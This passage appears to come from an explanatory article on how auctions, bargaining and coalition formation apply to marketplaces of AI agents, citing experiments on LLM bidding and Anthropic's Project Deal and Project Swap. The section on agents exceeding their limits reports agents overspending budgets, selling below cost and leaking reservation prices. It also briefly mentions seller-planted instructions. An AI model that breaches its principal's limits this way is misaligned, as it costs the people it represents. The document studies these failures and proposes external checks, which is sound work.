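| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 |

In the first-price auctions with private values, the three older models mostly bid too close to their value. In the second-price auctions, where there is no reason to bid below value, GPT-4o and Gemini mostly did so anyway, whereas people tend to bid above it. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from August 2025, bid almost perfectly under both rules.

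It did much worse in the "common value" rows. In those auctions the item was worth the same to everyone, between 20 and 29, and each bidder saw only an estimate that could be up to 20 too high or too low. The winner's curse arises in auctions like these. Suppose a translation will cost any of five providers 60, but none of them knows this, and they estimate 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, which is right on average. If each provider bids its estimate, the most optimistic one wins, and it loses 20 under the first-price rule or 10 under the second-price rule. It should have added a margin, because winning would probably mean its estimate was too low.

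All five models made larger errors in the first-price version than in the second-price one, as people do. The four-step proof doesn't apply here, because it assumes that a provider knows its own cost. Most of these common-value figures come from about 30 bids each, so their exact sizes are uncertain. Still, GPT-5-mini's difference between 0.2% and 14.8% under the same payment rule is hard to attribute to chance, and an operator shouldn't take good bidding in one setting as evidence of good bidding in the other.

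Zhu and colleagues tested whether language models, like people, bid more accurately in an ascending clock auction, where the best strategy is easier to work out. Four older models bid for items worth up to 49 dollars. In sealed second-price auctions, Gemma 3 27B bid an average of 5.3 dollars below its value for the item, and GPT-4o bid 3.3 dollars below. In ascending clock auctions with the same payment rule, these gaps shrank to 0.3 and 0.5 dollars. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash bid closer to their values in the sealed auctions and improved less with the clock.

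The models wrote a short plan before each sealed bid, most often to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin. This is sensible in a first-price auction but pointless in a second-price one. GPT-4o bid 82–88% of its value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

Stronger models don't always produce better markets. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, ran a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post offers and trade as soon as two offers cross. Offering your true value isn't always the best strategy in this format, so each trader has to judge when to stop haggling. With 11 buyers and 11 sellers, the best outcome was six trades at about 2 dollars. GPT-5.4 agents kept improving their offers by a cent at a time and averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round. In their worst round, they realised 36%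 of the possible gains. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did best and reached 91% by the fifth round, but its prices were still about three times as scattered as those in the economist Vernon Smith's 1962 experiment with people.

### When an agent doesn't see that honesty is safe

Suppose the provider agents all mistake the second-price auction for a first-price one and add 12% to their costs, roughly matching GPT-4o's shading. A bids 44.8 and B bids 61.6. A still wins, but the firm pays A 61.6 instead of 55, so B's padding costs the firm 6.6 and earns B nothing. If only A pads its cost, by half, it bids 60 and loses the job to B. A mistake shared by all the bidders therefore mainly shifts money from the firm to the winner, but the job can go to a provider with higher costs when only some bidders make the mistake.

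An operator that checks only who won will miss the first kind of damage. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two small models, giving the bidders values such as 40, 65 and 90. The winning bid exactly matched the bidder's value in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one with Llama 3.1 8B. The bidder with the highest value still won every auction, because the values were so far apart that even a bid of 75 beat the runner-up's 65. With closer values, the same bids could have led to the wrong winner.

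The second-price rule is still the better choice when some participants are confused. A's best bid is 40 no matter how B misreads the rules, because the proof doesn't depend on how r was chosen. Under the first-price rule, A would have to guess both B's cost and how B misreads the rules.

The operator can also explain the rule better. Zhu and colleagues kept the sealed second-price format and changed only the instructions:

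| Added to the instructions | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| The bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| A description of what happens if you win and if you lose | 3.20 | 1.29 |
| A request to consider what the others will do | 3.16 | 3.93 |
| An instruction to be risk-averse | 3.20 | 4.71 |

The two improvements are statistically significant as planned comparisons, but they just miss significance when the researchers correct for all 20 changes they tried. The direction of the effects still makes sense, because facts about the payoffs helped and an invitation to strategise hurt. The agents' written plans were a poor guide to the effect, since none of the 600 written after the first explanation repeated its point, even though the bids had improved. An operator should therefore judge its instructions by the bids that follow.

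More capable models mostly don't need the help, but the wording of the rule can still mislead them. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5 all bid exactly their value under the original wording. The researchers then rewrote the same rule to say that the other bids set a "price to win". The two GPT models still bid their value, but Claude Sonnet 5's average error jumped to 8.7 dollars, because in many of its plans it correctly worked out the best bid for a first-price auction instead.

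Even a clock auction can fail. In Shah and colleagues' runs, GPT-5-mini recognised and stated the best strategy but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so it recorded no clock bids. A sensible operator would test every model it expects to take part, using the exact text and format it plans to use, and repeat the test whenever the text or format changes.

### Jobs with several parts

The second-price rule extends to jobs with several parts through the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG. Providers bid on single parts or on packages of parts. The operator picks the combination of bids that covers the whole job at the lowest total cost, and pays each winner:

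payment = (lowest total cost if this winner had not taken part) − (cost of the other winners' work)

For the one-part translation, this gives A 55 − 0 = 55. Now suppose the job has two parts. Provider P offers to do both for 100, and provider S can do each part for 30. The cheapest choice is S for both parts, at 60. Without S, P would do the job for 100. S is the only winner, so it receives 100 − 0 = 100 and makes a profit of 40.

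To see why honesty is still best, write out a winner's profit, which is its payment minus its true cost:

profit = (lowest total cost without this winner) − (cost of the other winners' work + this winner's true cost)

S can't influence the first bracket. The second bracket is the total cost of the combination the operator chooses, counting S's true cost. The operator minimises that total if S reports its cost honestly. A lie can only lead the operator to choose a more expensive combination, which lowers S's profit.

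The formula is simple, but VCG is hard to use on a large scale.

The first difficulty is finding the cheapest combination of bids. Forty bids on various packages can be combined in about a trillion ways. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. VCG also requires solving it again for each winner, with that winner left out. Good software can solve moderately sized problems, but the operator of a big market will be tempted to take a shortcut.

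VCG can stop being truthful if the operator uses a shortcut to pick the winners. Suppose S is away, and P bids its true cost of 100 for the two-part job. Its rivals are Q, which bids 40 for part one, and R, which bids 90 for part two. P is the cheapest choice, but the operator first accepts the bid with the lowest price per part and then fills the gaps. P's price per part is 50, so the operator accepts Q and then has to add R, for a total of 130, and P gets nothing. If P instead bids 78, its price per part is 39, and it wins. Without P the total would have been 130, so the VCG formula pays P 130, for a profit of 30.

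The lie happens to lead to the cheapest outcome, but P had to know its rivals' bids to make it safely. If R had bid 50, the same lie would have earned P only 90 for work that costs it 100, so bidders are back to guessing what their rivals will bid. The operator can remove the need to guess by paying each winner the highest bid with which it would still have won under the shortcut. P could then win only for 80, which is less than its cost, so it has no reason to lie. But the job goes to Q and R at a cost of 130, when P could have done it for 100.

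VCG can also make the firm overpay badly. If P would do a five-part job for 100, and five specialists would each do a different part for 10, the specialists win at a total cost of 50. If any one of them were missing, the job would go to P for 100, so each specialist receives 100 minus the other four's cost of 40, which is 60. The firm pays 300 for work that P offered to do for 100. A provider like S therefore has a reason to pose as two providers, which a later section examines.

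If the firm could hire P whenever the VCG total exceeded 100, the mechanism would no longer be truthful, because the specialists would gain by exaggerating their costs. Each specialist's payment falls as the others' bids rise, so if all five bid 20, each receives 20, the total is 100, and they keep the job.

### Auctions inside agent systems

*Cost-Effective Communication* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DALA, a system that uses VCG within a team of language agents. The agents work on a shared problem and bid for the right to speak. Each agent drafts a message, and a trained network estimates how much the message would help the team. The bid is this estimate, adjusted for the round's average and divided by the message's length. An auctioneer accepts the set of messages with the highest total bid that fits within a token budget, and calculates a VCG payment for each speaker. Agents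 with little to add send a summary or a few keywords, or stay silent.

DALA scored 84.32% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and solved 91.21% of the programming problems in HumanEval on the first attempt. On a set of school mathematics problems it used 6.25 million tokens, while Fan and colleagues put rival methods at tens of millions. An auction can therefore help reduce unnecessary communication between agents.

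A marketplace designer can learn much less from it about honesty. All the agents share the team's reward, and the "payments" are penalties during training, so no agent has a principal who would profit from a lie. The design also departs from textbook VCG because the bids measure value per token, and the auctioneer maximises the sum of those ratios instead of the total value. With room for ten tokens, it would choose a one-token message worth 2 over a ten-token message worth 10.

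*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses self-interested agents instead. An agent buys a partly finished task, does one step and auctions the result to the next agent. The customer pays whichever agent finishes the task, and each earlier agent earns what the next buyer paid it, so the prices pass the reward back to earlier agents.

The choice of payment rule here affects two parties. Suppose a drafting agent auctions a draft to one of two editors, who value it at 60 and 45.

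| Rule | Winning editor pays | Drafter receives |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 45 | 60, with the platform adding 15 |
| Credit-conserving second-price | 45 | 45 |
| First-price, if the winner shades to 50 | 50 | 50 |

The second-price rule needs a subsidy, and the credit-conserving version pays the drafter less than its work is worth to the next agent. Gemp and colleagues prefer the first-price rule, although it leads agents to shade their bids again. They don't let the language models bid, because these misjudge both their chance of success and their token costs. Instead, each agent has a small separate network that learns what to bid from its wins and losses.

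They report that agents that are similar but not identical make a profit and still get the tasks done. When only one agent can do the next step, it bids as little as it can, the agents before it can't cover their costs, and the chain breaks down. Identical agents compete their profit down to zero and then have no reason to take part. The researchers made the agents bid truthfully in the second-price and credit-conserving auctions, so the comparison doesn't show whether agents would choose to.

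For auctions between strangers, Albayaydh and Zhao propose a message format for sealed VCG bids over A2A. Each bid contains the amount and a commitment, which is a digital fingerprint of the amount combined with a random number. Software between the agents lets only the auctioneer see the bids before the deadline. After the deadline, each bidder reveals its amount and random number, and the software checks them against the fingerprint, so nobody can change a submitted bid undetected. A final message gives the winner, the price and the payments. Albayaydh and Zhao would like A2A to adopt the format as an extension.

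Their experiment tested much less than this. It ran 30 auctions per model and measured whether the right bidder won and whether the winning bid was truthful. The results don't cover the commitment step, and they include no trial in which a bidder tried to change its bid or the auctioneer tried to cheat.

The auctioneer is the weak point in the design because it sees every amount in the first message. It could still invent a bid of 41, just above A's 40, and pay A 41 instead of 55. Bidders could prevent this by sending only the fingerprint before the deadline and the amount afterwards. The operator would then need a penalty for bidders that never reveal their amounts. Otherwise, a dishonest auctioneer could enter a dozen fake bids and reveal only the one that suits it.

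## Letting two agents bargain

An auction works best when several sellers offer nearly the same thing. If A is the only provider that translates legal German, the second-price rule pays it the reserve price. Unusual goods are also hard to auction, because no other seller has, for example, a folding bicycle with the same wear on its tyres. When a deal has many terms, an auction requires the buyer to announce beforehand how it will weigh price against delivery, confidentiality and revisions. In these cases the two sides can bargain instead, exchanging offers until one accepts or walks away.

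Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). The agents handle "tail-spend" contracts, the small purchases that staff rarely have time to haggle over.

### The zone of agreement

A party's reservation price is the worst price at which it would still prefer a deal to no deal. A's is its cost, 40, and the firm's is 100 if it has no other translator. Any price between the two leaves both better off, and this range is called the zone of agreement. If A's cost were 110, there would be no zone, and the best result would be a quick refusal.

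An alternative changes the reservation price. Once B has offered to do the same work for 70, the firm should never pay A more than 70. A buyer agent that collects a second quote before it starts haggling therefore helps its principal, even if it has no skill at negotiating.

The agents can also increase the total gain by trading one term for another. Suppose delivery on Tuesday instead of Thursday is worth an extra 20 to the firm and costs A an extra 5. Choosing Tuesday raises the total gain from 60 to 75, but agents that bargain only over price will miss the increase.

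Albayaydh and Zhao tested bargaining with two small Llama models. Two agents divided 100 units each of two goods, and each agent valued a different good twice as highly as the other. If each agent takes all of the good it prefers, their combined value is 400. If they split everything evenly, it is 300, or 75% of the maximum. In free conversation, the pairs that reached a deal averaged 75% with one model and 76% with the other, roughly the same as an even split. When the researchers required each offer to state a number for each good, Llama 4 Scout improved to 84%, but the smaller model hardly improved.

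### What patience is worth

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out where in the zone of possible agreement two perfectly rational bargainers would settle. In his model, they take turns making offers, and each rejection delays agreement by a round. A party with patience 0.9 values a gain next round at 90% of the same gain now.

Suppose the firm has patience 0.9, A has patience 0.8, and the firm makes the first offer. Let x be the share of the gain the firm takes when it makes the offer, and y the share A takes when A makes it.

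1. A can reject the firm's offer and wait for its own turn, which is worth 0.8y to it now. The firm offers A exactly that much, so x = 1 − 0.8y.
2. By the same reasoning, A offers the firm just enough to stop it waiting, so y = 1 − 0.9x.
3. Putting the second equation into the first gives x = (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.72), or about 71%.

The firm offers a price of 57, which gives it about 43 of the 60, and A accepts immediately. If A makes the first offer instead, the price is 61. Patience matters more than going first. If A were as patient as the firm, the firm would pay 68 even when it made the first offer.

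B's offer of 70 wouldn't change this. The firm would keep only 30 if it went to B, so its threat to leave isn't credible. A would need to respond only if B went below about 61.

An agent should bargain according to how long its principal can wait. The agent doesn't get tired, and another round may cost it a cent, but the firm needs its translation by Friday. If A learns about the court filing, it can stall. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and settle early when its principal could easily wait. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that training models to be agreeable may make them concede too soon, though their experiment didn't test this explanation.

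### Rules and tactics for conceding

Rubinstein's bargainers know each other's value, cost and patience, so they agree immediately. Computer scientists wanted procedures for agents that have to negotiate before they can agree.

Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin described the monotonic concession protocol in the early 1990s. In each round, both agents propose a deal at the same time. If either finds the other's proposal at least as good as its own, they have a deal. Otherwise, each must either repeat its proposal or make one that is better for the other agent in the next round. If both repeat their proposals, the talks end without a deal. As long as concessions have a minimum size, the bargaining must eventually end.

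The protocol doesn't determine who should concede. For this, Rosenschein and Zlotkin used a rule from the economist Frederik Zeuthen, in which each side calculates what fraction of its gain it would lose by giving in:

(gain from its own offer − gain from the other's offer) / gain from its own offer

Suppose the firm offers 45 and A asks for 80. By accepting A's price, the firm would lose (55 − 20)/55, or 64%, of its gain. By accepting the firm's price, A would lose (40 − 5)/40, or 88%, of its gain. The firm would lose the smaller share, so it concedes, raising its offer to 61, which is just enough to make A's share the smaller one. The agents continue like this until they meet at 70, where each gains 30. That price gives the largest product of the two gains, which John Nash had proposed as the solution to bargaining in 1950.

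But both sides need to know each other's gains to apply the rule. If A convincingly claims a cost of 60, they agree on 80.

Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings published tactics in 1998 that need no such knowledge. A buyer agent with T rounds until its deadline can set its offer in round t at:

opening offer + (limit − opening offer) × (t/T)^(1/β)

The number β determines how soon the agent concedes. Here the firm opens at 40, has a limit of 100 and allows ten rounds:

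| Tactic | β | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 0.2 | 42 | 75 | 100 |
| Steady | 1 | 70 | 94 | 100 |
| Eager | 5 | 92 | 99 | 100 |

Other tactics copy the opponent's concessions, for example by raising the offer by 5 whenever A comes down by 5. Others concede faster as a resource, such as the pool of remaining suppliers, runs out. An agent can also mix these tactics.

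A formula like this is easy to run outside the language model, which then only has to write the accompanying message. But the offers can reveal the firm's limit. If the steady firm offers 46, 52 and 58, and A knows that the deadline is round ten, A can work out that the offer will reach 100 by then and wait for it. The firm would do better to set the formula's final offer well below its real limit.

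### Why some worthwhile deals fail

Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and each side knows only its own number. Both write down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices.

Neither side wants to write its true number. In the best equilibrium, the buyer writes two thirds of its value plus 8.3, and the seller writes two thirds of its cost plus 25. They therefore trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, a quarter of the range. If a job is worth 60 to the buyer and costs the seller 45, the buyer writes 48.3 and the seller writes 55, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 15.

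Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that better rules can't fix this. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller with private, independent valuations whose possible ranges overlap, so neither can be sure a deal is worthwhile. In that setting, no mechanism can be truthful, efficient, voluntary and free of subsidy all at once. This holds even if honesty only has to be the best choice when the other side is honest too.

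The translation shows why. The operator could charge the firm only A's cost, 40, so that the firm has no reason to understate its value. It could pay A the firm's full value, 100, so that A has no reason to overstate its cost. But the operator would then have to add the missing 60. It could try to recover this through entry fees, but any fees high enough to cover the average subsidy would drive some participants away.

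Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, for numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100, no unsubsidised, voluntary mechanism can do better than the quarter-of-the-range result. The average gain per pair is 14.1 out of a possible 16.7, or about 84%. The parties miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, the ones with the smallest gains.

In the same example, a posted price of 50, which each side can only accept or refuse, captures 75% of the possible gains from trade and requires no strategy. Haggling can therefore improve on a well-chosen fixed price by at most nine percentage points here, although choosing the price well requires some idea of the likely values and costs.

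Some failed deals therefore result from private information, and an operator can't conclude from them that the agents are faulty. Two agents that honestly stated their limits and split the difference would close every worthwhile deal, but they would be easy to exploit. If A states 40 and the firm claims its limit is 41, the firm pays 40.5 instead of 70. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, surveys trading rules from floor traders to AI agents and concludes that technology has shifted the cost of such impossibility results without removing them. Competition reduces the cost, because a trader with many rivals gains less by misstating its price.

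### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade real goods, whereas most experiments on negotiating agents use imaginary ones. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office offered their own belongings. Claude, Anthropic's model, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without a fixed protocol, and people could not intervene.

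Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't learn which market was real or how the four differed until they had answered a survey. In the real market, which was all-Opus, agents closed 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total.

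The p-value in this table is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect:

| Effect | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku: deals per person | +2.1 | 0.001 |
| Opus as seller: chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Opus as seller: price of the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Opus as buyer: price of the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
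| Aggressive seller: chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | 0.43 |
| Aggressive buyer: price paid | +$0.56 | 0.778 |

The median price was 12 dollars, so a difference of two or three dollars is substantial. In the most striking case, the same broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for 65 dollars when Opus was the seller's agent and 38 dollars when Haiku was. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose which deals to pursue, so the estimated price effects may be too high if Opus was better at spotting opportunities.

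Instructions mattered less. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about 6 dollars more per item, but they had also named asking prices about 26 dollars higher in their interviews. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found a difference of around a dollar, which wasn't statistically significant. I don't think this proves that instructions are useless, since people chose their own instructions and the sample was small. The estimated effect of instructions on the chance of a sale was 5.2 points, nearly as large as the model's.

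People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. The group is too small to rule out a real preference for Opus. But these people could see the results of all four markets, whereas in an ordinary market the owner of the bicycle would never find out about the 65 dollars.

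Some agents also gave away their limits. One advertised for a bicycle and said it could spend up to 100 dollars, which was its whole budget. Another offered 3 dollars for ping-pong balls and said in the same message that it could buy something for under 5. A tougher seller would have asked for 4.99, but the sellers in this market were colleagues' agents.

### Project Swap

One agent in Project Deal bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled experiment, measured how well agents understand the people they represent. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading. Their agents then traded the books. Each person also ranked ten books so Anthropic could compare their ranking with their agent's.

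The agent and its principal agreed on which of two books was better 61% of the time, which Anthropic calls surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But of the 45 pairs that ten books make, the agent got only about 27 right, and guessing would get 22 or 23. The agents traded well, but better haggling doesn't help a principal whose agent is after the wrong book. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what the agents didn't know about their principals.

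Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions, and the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, reports that half of the 201 participants' agents were told to be ruthless and half to make sure that others also got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus gave about six times as much, or roughly 0.12. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* reports that the cooperative agents sometimes took a less preferred book so that everyone would get a book.

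Other evidence suggests that ruthlessness can backfire. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over deals such as job and rental contracts, and Realtid reports that warm agents consistently did better than cold ones. A job contract has many terms, and a friendly agent may learn more about which ones matter to the other side.

### Agents that exceed their limits

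*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest independent evidence on agents breaching their limits. Nine models bargained over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses, for up to 30 rounds. The seller agent knew the retail price and an estimated wholesale cost. The buyer agent knew the retail price and its budget. Both had instructions to stay within their limits, but no software enforced them.

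Some buyer agents spent more than their budget or paid more than the retail price. Some seller agents sold below cost, and some pairs kept talking without reaching a deal. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to o3, are old now, so the kinds of failure matter more than how often each model failed.

One of the five budgets was 20% below the seller's cost, so in any deal at that budget the buyer overspent or the seller sold at a loss. GPT-3.5 and the small Qwen2.5-7B still closed deals at above-average rates at every budget, including this one. A high closing rate can therefore be a sign that agents are agreeing to deals that break their limits.

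Models differed in bargaining skill here too, and the seller's skill affected the discount more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

Buyer agents with large budgets also settled sooner, although their instructions were to get the lowest possible price. Those with smaller budgets got significantly bigger discounts on the same products. So telling an agent its budget can cost its principal money, even if the agent never reveals that budget to the seller.

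Free conversation can also make it unclear whether the agents have reached a deal. Albayaydh and Zhao's software recorded 3 failures in 30 conversations with the smaller Llama model. From the transcripts, they found that two of the three pairs had agreed but had not put the word "ACCEPT" where the software looked for it. With a fixed format for offers and acceptances, both models reached a deal in every trial.

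### What to keep secret, and what to enforce outside the model

The principal has to decide what its agent may reveal:

| Information | Reveal it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation price | No | If A learns that the limit is 100, it can ask for 99 |
| Cost of delay | No | The firm can ask for delivery by Friday without mentioning the court |
| Rival offers | Only good ones | B's price of 60 helps the firm; B's price of 95 helps A |
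| Which terms matter most | Usually, in part | Otherwise the agents can't trade price for delivery |

Agents that reveal nothing about their priorities are likely to end up with something like the even split, worth 300 instead of 400.

The safest place for the reservation price is outside the agent. The firm can store its limit of 100 in ordinary software that the agent can't read, and tell the agent to aim for 60. The agent then can't leak the limit through carelessness, the pattern of its offers, or instructions that the seller has planted in a message (covered in a later section). If the talks stall at 60, the agent can ask its principal for more room. If the principal always agrees, sellers will learn to hold out.

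Several limits are also too important to leave to a prompt:

- Only a structured offer or acceptance, with the price in its own field, should bind the principal. Friendly text around it should bind nobody.
- Software should check each offer and acceptance against the limit before sending it. If it blocks one, only the agent that wrote it should get the error message, because a seller that saw the rejections could work out the limit.
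- The payment method should have its own cap, in case the check fails.
- The talks should end after a fixed number of rounds, to prevent endless loops.
- Large or unusual deals should wait for the principal's approval.

Albayaydh and Zhao built a checker of this kind between the two agents. It returned messages that broke the rules to the sender. It flagged suspicious messages, such as an offer worse for the sender than its previous one, but still let them through. The checker nearly halved the spread in deal efficiency for the smaller model but made little difference for the larger one. Average efficiency didn't change much for either model.

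Such checks also accept bad prices that fall under the cap. With a cap of 100, software blocks a price of 101 but accepts 99, even when B has offered to do the job for 70. The cap should fall to 70 as soon as B's quote arrives. Whoever controls the cap must not gain from a high price, which rules out the seller and any operator that earns a percentage of each sale.

Realtid, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic is considering how often an agent should consult its principal and whether the principal should sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. Realtid also reports that Project Swap's researchers suggest agents may need to be certified, as human brokers are, and tested on whether they have understood their client.

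None of this makes a weak agent bargain as well as a strong one. Vaccaro points out that capable agents could help people who have never been able to afford a negotiator, but also widen the gap if the best agents go mainly to the rich. An operator can give every participant the same model or replace haggling with a posted price. In the even-spread example, a posted price loses at most nine percentage points of the possible gains, and buyers using Haiku pay the same as buyers using Opus.

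## Forming teams and dividing the payment

Some jobs need several providers, and the providers can form a team themselves instead of leaving that to the buyer. A group of agents that acts together and shares what it earns is called a coalition. Suppose the firm needs a translation that a court will accept. Translator T can write it, checker L can review the legal wording, and data provider D can supply the terms German courts use. The firm won't pay for a draft T produces alone. It will pay for one that L has checked or that uses D's terms, and it will pay the most for one that has both.

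Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*, split coalition formation into three tasks:

1. Deciding which teams form.
2. Doing the work, which includes finding the most profitable way to use the members' combined resources.
3. Dividing the money.

These tasks affect one another. If D expects 5 from T's team and 10 from another, it will join the other team, even if it would add far more value to T's.

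### Dividing what a team earns

The usual starting point is a characteristic function, which assigns a value to every possible group. Here the value is the payment the group would receive minus its members' costs:

| Group | Earnings |
|---|---|
| T with L | 60 |
| T with D | 60 |
| T, L and D | 90 |
| Any other group | 0 |

The three earn the most together, but they will stay together only if no subgroup can do better by leaving. The divisions that meet this condition make up the core. T and L can earn 60 without D, so they must receive at least 60 between them, which leaves D at most 30. By the same reasoning, L gets at most 30, so T gets at least 30. Every division within these limits is in the core, from an equal split of 30 each to one that gives T all 90.

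The Shapley value gives a single division of the payment. Each member's share is the average amount by which its arrival raises the team's earnings, taken over all the orders in which the members could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | T adds | L adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, L, D | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| T, D, L | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| L, T, D | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| L, D, T | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| D, T, L | 60 | 30 | 0 |
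| D, L, T | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 20 | 20 |

T gets the most because no group earns anything without it. The division is in the core, since T and L together get 70, as do T and D, and either pair could earn only 60 on its own.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other division has all four of these properties: it pays out exactly what the team earned, treats members with identical contributions equally, gives nothing to a member that never adds anything, and gives each member the same total whether the team divides the earnings of two jobs separately or together.

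Ten members can join in 3.6 million orders, so large teams have to estimate each member's share from a random sample of orders. Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, tried this on a simulated team of eight. The eight shares added up to 0.224, and with 3,000 random orders, no estimate was off by more than 0.005. That is accurate enough to tell a key member from a redundant one, but perhaps not to settle a dispute between two members with similar shares.

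### When no division is stable

Suppose there are three providers, X, Y and Z. Any two of them can earn 60 together, all three can earn 75, and nobody earns anything alone. They earn the most when all three work together, but however they divide the 75, some pair could earn more by leaving.

A stable division has to give each pair of providers at least 60, so the amounts for the three pairs must add up to at least 180. That sum counts every provider twice, so the total payment must be at least 90. The three providers have only 75 to divide, so no division is stable and the core is empty.

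Suppose X, Y and Z start with 25 each. X and Y leave and take 30 each. Z, left with nothing, offers Y 35 to switch and keeps 25. X then offers Z 30 to drop Y, and so on. Software agents could repeat this cycle for a long time, and every new offer uses tokens.

The operator can end it by adding 15 to the team's earnings, so that each provider gets 30. It can also charge for leaving. At 25 each, a pair holds 50 and could earn 60, so a fee of 10 per departing pair removes the temptation. (A cartel could use such a fee to hold its members together in the same way.)

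### Searching for the best teams

A larger team can in principle do whatever its parts did separately, but it needs more messages and planning. Sandholm and colleagues also list possible antitrust penalties among the drawbacks of merging. Putting all the agents in one team is therefore not always best, so the operator has to look for the partition (a division of all the agents into separate teams) with the highest total value.

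Three agents can be partitioned into teams in 5 ways, and ten agents in 115,975. Sandholm and colleagues showed that a search must examine at least 2^(n−1) partitions of n agents, or 512 for ten agents, before it can guarantee anything about the best one it has found. The partitions examined must include every possible team, because a missing team might be worth more than all the others combined.

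The quickest way to cover every possible team is to check the full team of ten and then every way of splitting it in two. The best partition found is then worth at least a tenth of the true best, because the true best contains at most ten teams and the search has already covered each of them. Checking one more partition, in which every agent works alone, raises the guarantee to a fifth. After that, the guarantee improves more slowly. This suggests starting with everyone together, although starting with separate agents and merging them seems more natural.

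The number of partitions needed still doubles with each additional agent, and for 30 agents it is about 537 million. *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014) points out that the guarantee can also be weak, leaving open that the best partition is 12 times better than the one found. Later algorithms are faster in practice, and there are three main approaches:

- Dynamic programming takes each possible team, smallest first, and works out whether it is worth more whole or split in two. It reuses the answers for larger teams. It finds the best partition, but gives no answer until it has finished.
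- Branch-and-bound groups partitions by team size. Suppose the best team of four is worth 80 and the best team of three is worth 50. No partition into teams of four, three and three can then be worth more than 180. If the search has already found one worth 190, it can skip all 2,100 partitions of that shape. It can also stop early and return the best partition so far, which makes it an "anytime" algorithm.
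- Heuristic search moves from one partition to another by splitting and merging teams, without any guarantee.

The fastest exact methods combine the first two. *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2024) reports that a hybrid algorithm, SMART, beat the previous fastest algorithms on every type of problem tested. Exact methods still handle only around 30 agents. *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) describes the same group's heuristic method, SALDAE, which handles thousands.

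All these algorithms take the value of each team as given. Ten agents can form 1,023 teams, and an operator will have seen very few of them at work. For a marketplace of AI agents, estimating the teams' values is likely to be a bigger problem than searching through the teams.

### When agents care who is on the team

In a hedonic game, each agent's preferences depend only on who else is in its team. This model suits cases where agents choose their partners directly and don't negotiate over shares of the payment.

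A partition is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move to another team or work alone. It is individually stable if any move that would benefit an agent would make some member of the team it joins worse off. In hedonic games, a partition is core-stable if no group of agents could form a new team that all of them prefer to their current teams.

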